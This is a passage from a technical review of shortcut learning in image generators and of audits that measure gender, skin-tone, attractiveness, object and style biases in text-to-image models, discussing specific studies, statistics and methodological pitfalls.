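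Adding more data of the same kind may not help much with combinations missing from the training set. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes models trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images of four shapes in eight colours. Covering more of the 32 combinations improved results on unseen ones more than adding images of combinations already covered. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports something similar for harder scenes. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers held out more of them, and larger datasets helped only a little. For a model trained on camels in deserts, a few hundred photographs of camels in snow would presumably improve its images of camels in snow more than another million desert photographs.

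### Evidence that generators can separate cues

In other experiments, models have generated combinations that were absent from their training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) used datasets with perfect correlations. In one, each of three simple shapes always had its own colour, size and orientation. A hundred classifiers trained on this data all relied on colour, but diffusion models trained on it sometimes mixed the attributes, for example by drawing a heart in another shape's colour. A model trained on photographs of faces in which every child was a boy also generated girls.

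How often these mixtures appeared depended on when training stopped. Early on they were common, but the pictures were poor. As training continued, the pictures improved and the mixtures became rarer, until the model reproduced the data almost exactly and largely stopped mixing. An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), called the ability to represent cues independently "inherent" to diffusion models, whereas the later version ties it to particular training intervals. The later, more cautious wording fits better. If the data never contain a girl, a model that matches them exactly will never draw one, so every new combination is, strictly speaking, an error. The models also took no prompts, so the mixtures appeared by chance and nobody could request them.

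*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) tested requests for a combination missing from the training data. It trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle. At first the models drew something close to one of the familiar kinds, typically a small red circle if size changed the pixels more visibly than colour, or a large blue one if colour did.

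Park and colleagues then compared three ways of getting the small blue circle at each stage of training. With an ordinary prompt, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and the others never did. Strengthening the component for "blue" in the activations worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, as did exaggerating the colour value in the prompt. The network could therefore draw the combination about 2,000 steps before an ordinary prompt first produced it. For the runs that eventually succeeded, the researchers took the part of the finished network that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions. Those versions responded to ordinary prompts from about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the network had already separated the concepts and learned to link the prompt to them last.

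A model trained on real photographs that included no women in hats still drew women without hats after two million training steps, but changing its activations made it draw the hats. This looks like a shortcut under the working definition, even though the network can draw the combination. A failed override test therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to draw something.

Incomplete captions can create the same problem. People rarely caption a picture "red strawberry", because the colour seems obvious. Park and colleagues imitated this by deleting "red" from the descriptions of red triangles, the only triangles in the data. With no deletions, the model could draw a blue triangle on request. As they deleted more, the triangles it drew when asked for blue ones turned purple and finally red. The training images were the same throughout, so an audit of the images alone would have missed the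 cause.

### Does generative training resist shortcuts?

Li and colleagues argue that a generative objective protects against shortcuts. They turned generators into classifiers, which had the best score on the hardest test in all five of their benchmarks. On tissue scans from a hospital absent from the training data, their generative classifier scored 90.8%, against 78.3% for an ordinary classifier. The margin was much smaller on the worst group in a set of celebrity faces, where it scored 69.4%, against 68.9% for the best alternative.

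In their most carefully matched comparison, two language models of the same architecture and size classified comments from CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. The discriminative model read a comment and predicted whether it was toxic. The generative model learned to write comments after a label, and classified a new comment by checking which label made its words more probable. The generative model had higher worst-group accuracy, at 61.4% against 35.7%, but much lower average accuracy, at 79.8% against 91.4%.

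In *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026), Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon dispute the general claim. They object in particular to a toy experiment in which Li and colleagues compared two classical statistical methods. The generative method assumes that the data follow bell curves, which these data largely did, so it had an advantage unrelated to its objective. Kasa and colleagues instead trained two small neural networks (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) in the same way on similar data, in which a misleading feature agreed with the right answer 90% of the time. The generative network consistently did worse than the discriminative one on the worst group, and did little better than guessing when they added irrelevant features. A comparison of two transformers (the type of network behind most language models) showed the same pattern.

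Kasa and colleagues also planted a shortcut in film reviews. They had a language model rewrite the reviews so that, 90% of the time, positive ones were in Gen Z slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English. Both BERT, an ordinary classifier, and GPT-2, used generatively, were about 90% accurate overall. On the worst combination of style and sentiment, BERT's accuracy was about 27% and GPT-2's was almost zero. The two models differ in architecture and earlier training, so the researchers treat this result only as supporting evidence.

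On CivilComments, the two research teams report opposite results. Of the models trained from scratch in the Amazon experiments, the largest BERT scored 42.2% on the worst group and the largest GPT-2, which is generative, scored 36.7%. The smallest generative model scored zero on that group, but it had probably learned nothing about toxicity, let alone a demographic shortcut. Its 88.6% accuracy and weighted F1 of 0.833 are what a model would get by calling every comment harmless, though the paper presents the zero as complete failure on the hardest group.

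The choice of final model may explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues chose theirs by an accuracy score that weights the toxic and harmless classes equally, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to harmless comments, which are far more numerous. A classifier that flags comments more readily tends to have lower average accuracy but higher accuracy on its worst group, as in Li and colleagues' results.

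Both sides agree that a generator learns the misleading feature along with the relevant one, but they disagree about which has more influence on the answer. Slang affects nearly every word of a review, while the sentiment may depend on two or three, so style can easily dominate the probability of the whole text. Changing how the model gives its answer can help. Kasa and colleagues trained another GPT-2 to write the text first and the label last, then had it predict only the label. On CivilComments, the large version scored 54.0% on the worst group, better than BERT. Li and colleagues found that their generative method lost its advantage when they made the relevant feature noisier, so neither paper supports a rule for every dataset.

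### Good classification and skewed samples

Even if Li and colleagues are right about classification, a generator that classifies well can still produce skewed pictures. Suppose a model has learned the Waterbirds data perfectly, and the test picture is a gull in a forest. A forest is 19 times as probable behind a landbird as behind a waterbird (95% against 5%), but the gull's shape might be 1,000 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird. The whole picture is then about 53 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird (1,000 / 19), so the model classifies it correctly. When the same model generates waterbirds, it still puts 95% of them on water.

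Classification starts from a picture that already contains the unusual combination, whereas generation has to choose the background. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) shows the other side of the same benchmark. Its diffusion model, trained on Waterbirds, reproduced the link between birds and backgrounds in its samples, and the paper concludes that such models amplify the biases in their data. (The researchers wanted this, because they used the skewed pictures to train more robust classifiers.)

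Neither result shows whether the model has a shortcut in the sense used here. A model that accepts only the label "waterbird" can't be asked for a waterbird in a forest, so nobody can run the override test on it. Likewise, GPT-2's poor classification of the film reviews doesn't show that it would fail to write a glowing review in Shakespearean English if asked.

### The limits of small worlds

Coloured digits are useful because colour and digit have no natural connection, but most correlations that matter in practice have some basis in the world. Digit models also handle simpler requests, each made of two labels from a fixed list, while a text-to-image model has to interpret open-ended language after training on captions that leave out most of what the pictures show. CoInD needs a fixed list of labels and a label from it for every attribute of every training image, and Gaudi and colleagues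 acknowledge that adding new values requires retraining the model.

Experiments with few possible combinations can also make combining concepts look easier than it is. Park and colleagues' circle models were trained on three of the four possible combinations, whereas the incomplete digit set contained 19 of 100. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* makes a related criticism of earlier successes. Most involved single objects whose attributes varied continuously, so the training data covered the possibilities densely.

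Results can differ even on the same photographs. Park and colleagues trained a model from scratch on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, while holding out a combination of gender and smiling, and the model eventually learned to produce the missing combination. Gaudi and colleagues also trained from scratch on CelebA with a combination of gender and smiling held out, but after 500,000 training steps their ordinary model produced smiling men for 2.51% of direct requests. The networks and training differed, and it isn't clear which difference mattered. Measurement is also less reliable outside the toy worlds. The classifier that judged the faces recognised smiles in real photographs only 92.1% of the time, while the digit classifier never got a colour wrong.

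## Counting the people in generated images

The experiments with coloured digits worked because the researchers could choose the training data. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model, and often they can't even see the data. They can still prompt the model and count what appears in the pictures. Most of these *sampling audits* count people by apparent gender, race or skin tone. They are good at finding defaults, but few also prompt the model for something other than the default, which is necessary to find a shortcut.

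### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often an image model draws engineers as women. The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Write a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of an engineer", that doesn't mention gender.
2. Generate many images from it, each with a different seed.
3. Run an *attribute detector* on every image. This is usually another neural network, which labels the person as a woman or a man.
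4. Discard the images that show nobody, or nobody whose gender is clear, and calculate the share of women among the rest.
5. Compare that share with a reference distribution, such as an even split, employment statistics or the training data.

The people in the images don't exist, so the labels can only describe how they look. Nearly all audits use two genders, partly because the models rarely generate figures that a detector labels as anything else. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) added "nonbinary" to its detector's options, and that label was applied to 332 of about 5.7 million figures.

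### How many images are enough

The share of women in a sample is only an estimate of the model's underlying rate. For a measured rate p and n images, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) used 500 generated images for each prompt. If 50 of the 500 show women, the rate is 10% with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7.4% and 12.6%. Halving the margin would take four times as many images.

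The formula fails if the sample contains no women, because it gives a margin of zero. The auditor can instead work out how high the true rate could be before such a sample became unlikely. If p is the true rate of women, the chance of seeing none in 20 images is (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so 20 men in a row are still compatible with a model that generates a woman one time in seven. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts with three models, and in 32% of those 300 sets everyone with a clear gender was a man. The models may well generate women for some of those prompts.

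Small samples also inflate some bias scores. Lyu and colleagues take the difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, ignore its direction, divide by the total and average over all the prompts. A score of 0 means perfect balance and 1 means that every prompt produces a single gender. Since a surplus of women on one prompt can't cancel a surplus of men on another, chance alone pushes the score up. A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt and 0.375 with only four. (The three models scored between 0.63 and 0.75, far more than chance would produce.)

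The margin of error also applies only to the wording tested. In the images that Seshadri and colleagues generated, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Generating another thousand images from the first prompt would make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but it wouldn't show how the model depicts attorneys in general.

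### Errors in the detector

A detector's mistakes change the rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = true rate × share of women labelled correctly + (1 − true rate) × share of men labelled as women

If 10% of the people are women and the detector mislabels 5% of each gender, the measured share of women is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14%. The estimate is too high because there are nine times as many men as women, so far more men are labelled as women than women as men. Adding images narrows the margin of error around 14% but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 10%. An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true share, but has to measure those rates on images like the ones in the audit.

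Real detectors don't make equal errors in both directions. Lyu and colleagues had two people label all 6,000 images, then ran seven existing detectors on them. All seven were less accurate on women than on men. The table applies the equation to the accuracies of five of them.

| Detector | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Reading if 10% are women | If 50% are | If 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
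| CLIP | 90% | 97% | 11% | 46% | 81% |
| FairFace | 88% | 99% | 10% | 45% | 80% |
| MiVOLO | 81% | 99% | 9% | 41% | 73% |
| Face++ | 77% | 98% | 9% | 39% | 70% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 37% | 96% | 7% | 20% | 34% |

FairFace would estimate the share of women correctly for an occupation with 10% women, but ten points too low for one with 90%. This assumes that its error rates are the same for every prompt, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The most common finding in this literature is that models draw too many men, and errors of this kind exaggerate it.

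Deciding which images to discard is also difficult. In about 12% of the images, the two people couldn't identify a gender, for instance because the picture showed a crowd, an empty room or somebody's back. Plain CLIP labels such images anyway. A stricter variant keeps an image only if CLIP is at least 90% confident, but it discarded 81% of the usable images and gave one model a bias score of 0.80 when the correct figure was 0.63. Small samples may explain part of that inflation, since the variant left only three or four images for a typical prompt. Lyu and colleagues got within 1.3% of the correct scores by checking for a single clear face before using CLIP.

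Detectors may also use the background to infer gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the gender of people in four collections of photographs using only information about their surroundings. Classifiers given a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, and those given the scene with the person blacked out were right 58% to 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that relied on such cues might label a woman in a garage as a man, and the audit would then find a stereotype that came partly from the detector.

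Hirota and colleagues' evidence for this objection is indirect, because they tested models that answer questions about photographs, such as whether the person could become a salesperson, rather than gender detectors on generated images. They found that slightly blurring the background could drastically change the measured gender bias. Girrbach and colleagues cropped each person out of the picture before labelling them to guard against this problem. Their detector then agreed with human labels on 228 of 229 images from a separate collection. That is reassuring, but a crop still includes clothes, tools and some of the background. Pasting the same generated people onto different backgrounds, as was done with birds to make the Waterbirds dataset, would test the objection directly.

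### Audits of open models

Girrbach and colleagues ran an unusually large audit, with 3,217 prompts covering 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Each prompt came in five wordings, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 each generated 40 images per wording, for a total of 3,217,000. The researchers discarded images that showed no person, no clear gender, or both men and women, which left 2,293,295. They also dropped a prompt for any model that had fewer than 100 usable images out of 200, so the margin of error for a single prompt is at most about ten percentage points.

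The models drew more men than women overall. Women made up 88% of the people looking after babies and 85% of those doing crafts, but 3% of those mowing lawns and 2% of those involved with football. Occupations were the most lopsided group, with women making up 96% of the people in nursing jobs and 1% of those in construction. Prompts mostly skewed toward the same gender in all five models, and larger models weren't noticeably more balanced.

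Official US figures on the share of women were available for 365 of the occupations. Where most workers are men, the images showed an even larger share of men in 79% to 88% of occupations, depending on the model. Where most workers are women, the images showed an even larger share of women in 41% to 63% of occupations. A general tilt towards men would explain the first result but not the second, so the models seem to combine such a tilt with stereotypes about particular jobs. Girrbach and colleagues describe the remaining cases as reduced bias, which can mislead because the label would also cover an occupation where women hold 60% of the jobs but make up 5% of the people in the images.

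These results show only default behavior, because the prompts left gender open. Girrbach and colleagues point out that they didn't test requests such as "a female engineer".

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) introduced a way to show a model's defaults to people who don't read statistics. They aligned many portraits from Stable Diffusion XL for each of 40 prompts, such as "a judge" or "a nurse", and took the median colour at every pixel to make one composite face. A classifier labelled only six of the 40 composites as women. In a study with 291 people, the composites conveyed the biases about as well as a table and took 32% less time to view. However, a prompt that produces 60% men and one that produces 99% men can both give a male median face, so six out of 40 is not an estimate of the share of women in the model's images.

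### Audits of commercial products

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood in late January 2026. Each system produced 400 images for each of four prompts, 3,200 in all. Each prompt was a phrase from the table with only the word "photorealistic" added.

| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT |
|---|---|---|
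| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The two systems have opposite defaults on three of the four prompts. With 400 images the margin of error is below five points, so chance can't explain the differences between prompts. GPT's overall figure of 29.4% mostly reflects the choice of phrases, and would have been 15% without "someone".

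The people generated by the two systems differed in skin tone, even though a detector labelled about 96% of those from each system as white. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI, 94% of GPT's images for "a person" were type I or II, compared with 28% of Gemini's. Balestri suggests that make-up accounts for part of the gap, because Gemini generated mostly women and blush on the cheeks darkens the measured skin tone. The audit measured only defaults, since no prompt requested a particular gender or race.

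Balestri speculates that Gemini's surplus of women comes from a deliberate correction for male bias and that GPT's surplus of men reflects uncorrected web data. The audit can't test this because it treats both systems as black boxes. A commercial product may rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that DALL·E 2 would produce a more diverse range of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. Its documentation for DALL·E 3 told developers that the system would rewrite their prompts automatically and return the new wording with the image. If "a person" becomes "a young woman in a sunlit café", counting women tells us more about the rewriting than about the image model.

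Prompt rewriting might explain an odd result in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025), which compared five models on five occupations. From neutral prompts, DALL·E 3 drew 80% of its chief executives and 90% of its software engineers as Asian, while none of the other four models exceeded 10% for chief executives or 30% for software engineers. This explanation is a guess, because there were only ten images per prompt and the image records don't include any rewritten prompts. An auditor who saved the rewritten prompts could count how often they mentioned race or gender.

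The objection doesn't apply to Girrbach and colleagues, who used open models with their own prompts, so no hidden step rewrote the prompts before they reached the models. Auditing the finished product is also the right approach for someone who wants to know what the public sees. The objection matters when a researcher uses such an audit as evidence of what the image model itself has learned.

### Attractiveness as a default

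Prompts rarely specify how good-looking a person should be. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) reported on 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8. Most of their prompts combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national terms with a sex and an occupation, and none mentioned beauty. They used three neural networks to score the attractiveness of 51,300 generated faces and 89,435 photographs of real people. On both main scores, faces from 24 of the 27 systems rated significantly higher than the photographs. The average gaps were 1.23 and 0.94 standard deviations.

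The researchers also asked 550 people in the US to rate 1,374 of the images, and the ratings again cast doubt on the automated scores. Those scores showed the gap shrinking with newer releases. For Midjourney, it fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. In the human ratings, it rose from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. The automated scores correlated only moderately with the human ratings (0.48 to 0.61), so Alvero and colleagues rely on the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces.

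All three automated scores were lowest for faces generated from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people. A biased scorer alone could produce that ranking. Alvero and colleagues therefore compared generated faces with photographs within each group, which cancels any fixed penalty a scorer applies to a group. The gain in score over photographs was still 0.45 to 0.73 standard deviations larger for White faces than for Black faces. This comparison can't rule out a scorer that gives a larger boost for the same lighting or make-up on some faces than on others.

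A default like this can have consequences even if users could override it. In a simulated hiring task, 570 people judged job applicants, including 12 whose photographs and qualifications were the same for every participant. Participants who also saw profiles with AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of those 12 to an interview, while those who saw only ordinary photographs advanced 77.4%. The generated faces were chosen for their high ratings (5.75 out of 7, against 2.99 for the real faces they replaced), so typical generated images may have a weaker effect.

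### Where the skew comes from

A model may copy a skew from its training data or make it worse, which researchers call *bias amplification*. Seshadri and colleagues could investigate this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are now old models, because their training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training images whose captions named the occupation and generated 500 images from each of four neutral prompts. With G as the percentage of women in the generated images and T as the percentage in the training images, their measure is:

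amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In the paper's example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. With 500 images in each sample, the margin of error on that difference is about five points. Across all occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average amplification of 12.57 points.

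This is puzzling, since models are trained to match their data. Seshadri and colleagues traced most of the discrepancy to the captions. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Among the training images of mechanics, 68% of captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% for men. An audit's gender-neutral prompt resembles the captions that omit gender, and the images with those captions show a smaller share of women than the training data as a whole.

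For engineers, women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of the images whose captions didn't. An even mixture of the two gives the overall figure of 25%. The naive comparison measures the model's output against this overall figure, P(woman | "engineer" in the caption). But the neutral prompt doesn't mention gender, so the right baseline is P(woman | "engineer" in the caption and no mention of gender). That baseline and the model's rate are both 10%, so the amplification for engineers disappears.

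Other differences between captions and prompts also matter. Training images with "president" in the caption included heads of local business associations and a basketball team executive, while the model mostly drew national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also compared the generated images with only the 500 training images whose captions were most similar to the prompt.

| Training images used for comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
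|---|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, and the average for version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. For captions that didn't mention gender, the average was 2.05 points.

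Both restrictions together leave some amplification unexplained. In version 1.4, it was still 8.72 points for prompts that began "A portrait photo of", compared with 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of". Guidance could be one cause, since it sometimes pulls outputs towards common combinations. The averages also leave out occupations in which the majority gender changed between the training and generated images. The detector kept only images that CLIP labelled with at least 90% confidence, a rule very similar to the one that performed so badly for Lyu and colleagues. Applying the same rule to both sets of images should cancel some of the error if CLIP makes similar mistakes on photographs and generated images.

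The result changes the explanation for the skew but not its size. Somebody who types "engineer" still gets women 10% of the time. The model has learned a habit of caption writers, who tend to leave gender out when the engineer is a man. Park and colleagues produced the same kind of effect on purpose by deleting "red" from the captions of red triangles. To address the cause, Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to look more like the prompts people use.

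Repeating the study on newer models is difficult because the makers of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 haven't released their training images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) provides labels for the people in a related public collection, which should make training data easier to measure, but only for models trained on such data. Girrbach and colleagues report amplification in newer models, but they measure it relative to the US workforce. Their comparison therefore can't separate a skew already in the training images from one the model added, or detect the effect of captions. The paradox has a good explanation for two models from 2022, but whether that explanation holds for current models is an open question.

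### When the prompt names the attribute

The experiment with captions as prompts also comes close to an override test. When a caption mentioned gender, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the gender shown in the original training image 98.41% of the time. So the model usually drew a female mechanic when asked for one, which suggests most of its skews by occupation are defaults and not shortcuts.

An average that high can still hide a shortcut. If the 62 occupations counted equally, a model that failed on every gendered caption for one of them and succeeded on all the others would score about 98.4%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but only separate figures for each occupation could rule it out. The captions also came from the model's training data and often included other clues to gender, such as a beard, so a short request like "a female mechanic" might be harder. Changing the gender may also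 leave other stereotypes in place. Seshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which stereotypes persisted even when the prompt explicitly contradicted them.

Raza and colleagues used less specific requests, comparing neutral prompts with prompts that asked for diversity. Some models went from one extreme to the other. Grok-2 went from no women among its chief executives to only women, and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went from only White nurses to only Black ones. Other changes were too small to interpret. Flux went from 56% women among chief executives to 33%, which could easily be chance with ten images or fewer in each group. These results show that wording can greatly change a model's default output, but not whether a model can produce a particular combination, because none of the prompts included one.

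Limited evidence suggests that prompts can shift the default for attractiveness. Alvero and colleagues tested their automated scores on 26,382 existing images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, whose prompts had explicitly requested attractive or unattractive people. The scores separated the two groups by a wide margin, so those models do respond to the request. The comparison doesn't establish whether the "unattractive" faces scored as low as faces in ordinary photographs.

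None of these audits ran a proper override test, though one would require few new methods. An auditor could request "a female construction worker" and "a male nurse" a few hundred times each, then compare the success rates with those for similar prompts about jobs where the same model already draws men and women about equally often.

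## Backgrounds, objects and styles in generated images

Counting the people in generated images can't show whether a model links camels with deserts. Even in images of people, it leaves out most of the picture. A model could draw equal numbers of women and men and still put every woman in a kitchen and every man in a workshop. To find links like these, researchers have to compare whole images, and they need a way to decide what to look for.

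### Changing one word

One method is to use *matched prompts*, which differ by one word, and generate an image from each with the same seed. Both runs then start from the same noise, so only the word differs. If "a woman playing music" produces a harp and "a man playing music" a guitar, the change of word caused the change of instrument. But almost any change of wording will alter some details, so a single pair is weak evidence of a shortcut. The test needs many pairs, and a second change of wording for comparison.

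Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, used triplets of prompts. They took captions that mentioned a "person" or "people" from four collections of captioned images and made two copies of each, one with "woman" or "women" and one with "man" or "men". They also had ChatGPT write 811 sentences about professions, and made the two copies of these by adding "female" or "male". This gave nearly 73,000 triplets, and about 234,000 images for each of three 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion.

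They then measured whether the neutral version was closer to the feminine or the masculine one at three stages: the text encoder's output, the denoised image while still in compressed form, and the finished picture. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows averages for one collection, over 418 triplets and five seeds. CLIP and DINO are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers.

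| Stage | 1.4, with "woman" | 1.4, with "man" | 2.1, with "woman" | 2.1, with "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| After denoising | 0.770 | 0.798 | 0.755 | 0.782 |
| Picture (CLIP) | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Picture (DINO) | 0.543 | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.566 |

The neutral prompt is closer to the masculine one in every row. Wu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in every collection and version, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

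The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because cosine similarity has no natural unit. A gap of a few hundredths could arise without any effect on the background. Suppose two pictures from the same seed have a similarity of 0.85 if they show people of the same gender and 0.75 otherwise. If "person" produces a man 60% of the time, the neutral pictures will average 0.81 against the "man" pictures and 0.79 against the "woman" pictures. So the gaps in the table may reflect little more than a modest surplus of men, which counting faces would also have shown.

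Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text encoder and passes from there into the picture, but the figures support this only loosely. Versions 1.4 and 2.1 have different text encoders. The gap in the text shrank from 0.022 in version 1.4 to 0.002 in version 2.1, while the gap after denoising barely changed. Similarities from different encoders aren't strictly comparable, but a bias that came mainly from the text should probably have shrunk in the pictures too. A stronger test would set the encoder's output for "person" midway between its outputs for "woman" and "man" and generate the pictures again.

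### Objects that change with gender

Counting objects gives more specific evidence. Wu and colleagues used a detector to list the objects in each picture, then gave every object a score:

score = count in "man" pictures / (count in "man" pictures + count in "woman" pictures)

A score of 0.5 means no preference. In one set of pictures from version 2.0, bow ties scored 1 and veils 0, which is unsurprising because clothing is conventionally gendered. But "child" scored 0.31, meaning children appeared more than twice as often with women as with men, and "salad" scored 0.22. "Skateboarder" scored 0.89 and "golfer" 0.86. These two labels describe people, so a detector that applied them more readily to men could have produced the same scores by itself.

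Wu and colleagues checked the detector on 100 pictures by looking for the nouns in the pictures' prompts. Only 8 of the 235 nouns the detector reported named things that were not in the picture, but it missed many things that people could see, such as streets. These misses would distort the comparison only if they were more common for one gender.

Sorting objects by whether the caption named them helps separate defaults from shortcuts. Objects that no caption mentioned, such as a basket at a picnic or the grass under it, differed significantly between the genders in every collection. Most collections showed no significant difference for objects that the caption did name. When a caption mentioned an umbrella, the model apparently drew one about as reliably for a woman as for a man.

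This is close to the override test in the working definition, with each gender as the control for the other. The models passed on average, so most of these gendered objects seem to be defaults. But the test pooled all the named objects, so it could easily have missed a few combinations of gender and object on which the models fail. Captions of ordinary photographs also rarely describe anything that goes against a stereotype.

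### Historical periods and visual styles

The same approach works for style if the word that changes is a date. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) wrote prompts of the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]", using 100 activities found in every era, such as farming and listening to music. They paired each activity with five centuries and five decades, and generated ten images per prompt with each of three models. None of the prompts mentioned a style.

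A classifier then sorted the 30,000 images into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs. It was trained on these classes using images from WikiArt, an online art collection, and correctly classified 89% of those held back for testing. The researchers relabelled photographs with almost no colour as monochrome. The table gives the most common style for some of the periods and its share of the 1,000 images in each cell.

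| Period | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Engraving, 93% | Painting, 86% | Painting, 88% |
| 18th century | Engraving, 89% | Painting, 79% | Painting, 84% |
| 19th century | Engraving, 61% | Painting, 64% | Painting, 58% |
| 1910s | Monochrome, 73% | Monochrome, 82% | Monochrome, 75% |
| 1970s | Photograph, 33% | Photograph, 85% | Photograph, 91% |
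| 21st century | Illustration, 83% | Photograph, 94% | Photograph, 84% |

For the early centuries, Stable Diffusion XL tends to produce images that look like engravings, while the other two models tend to produce images that look like paintings. The pictures that survive from those centuries are the same for every model, so they can't fully explain these styles. Something in each model's training data or captions must also affect the style.

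De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also tried to override the styles by generating the Stable Diffusion XL images again with prompts that asked for photorealism and discouraged monochrome. The share of engravings fell only from 93% to 83% for the 17th century and from 89% to 80% for the 18th. For the 1910s, paintings replaced monochrome as the most common style, at 78%. Photographs didn't become the most common style in any period.

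This looks like a shortcut, but the 21st century serves as a control. Nothing ties the present day to illustration, yet the same request raised the share of illustrations from 83% to 90%. The model may be bad at photorealism in general, the wording may have had the opposite effect, or a classifier trained on WikiArt may misclassify this model's glossy photographs as illustrations. These problems don't explain why the failures were engravings for the 17th century and illustrations for the 21st, so a link between the early centuries and engraving probably persisted despite the request.

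A model can also link an activity to modern objects. The researchers had a language model list things that would be out of place in each scene, then used vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to check the images for them. Some images showed headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. The activity's usual modern equipment appeared even though the prompt specified the period.

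### Prompts that contradict a learned link

Huberman and colleagues' contradictory prompts come closest to a large-scale override test. The researchers used Whoops!, an existing set of 500 prompts for scenes that defy common sense, along with a subset of 100 especially difficult ones and 40 new prompts of their own. GPT-4o rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt, and the researchers multiplied the average by 20.

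| Prompts | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-dev, staged | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops! (500) | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Difficult subset (100) | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| New prompts (40) | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

These scores are ratings, not success rates, and the study doesn't report how often a model failed outright. A score of 78.9 corresponds to 3.9 out of 5, where 4 means the image is mostly accurate. FLUX.1-dev averaged 2.2 on the difficult subset, where 2 means the image badly misrepresents key elements and 3 means the main subjects are there but an important attribute or action is missing or wrong. Since the researchers chose that subset for its difficulty, we can't use it to estimate how often unusual requests fail in general.

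The prompts also test different things. "A train on asphalt" and "A koala in an Asian landscape" resemble a camel in snow, but a glove with six fingers mainly tests counting, which image models do badly whatever the subject. The scores pool these prompts and include no matched controls, such as a bus on asphalt. They show that unusual combinations are hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from learned links.

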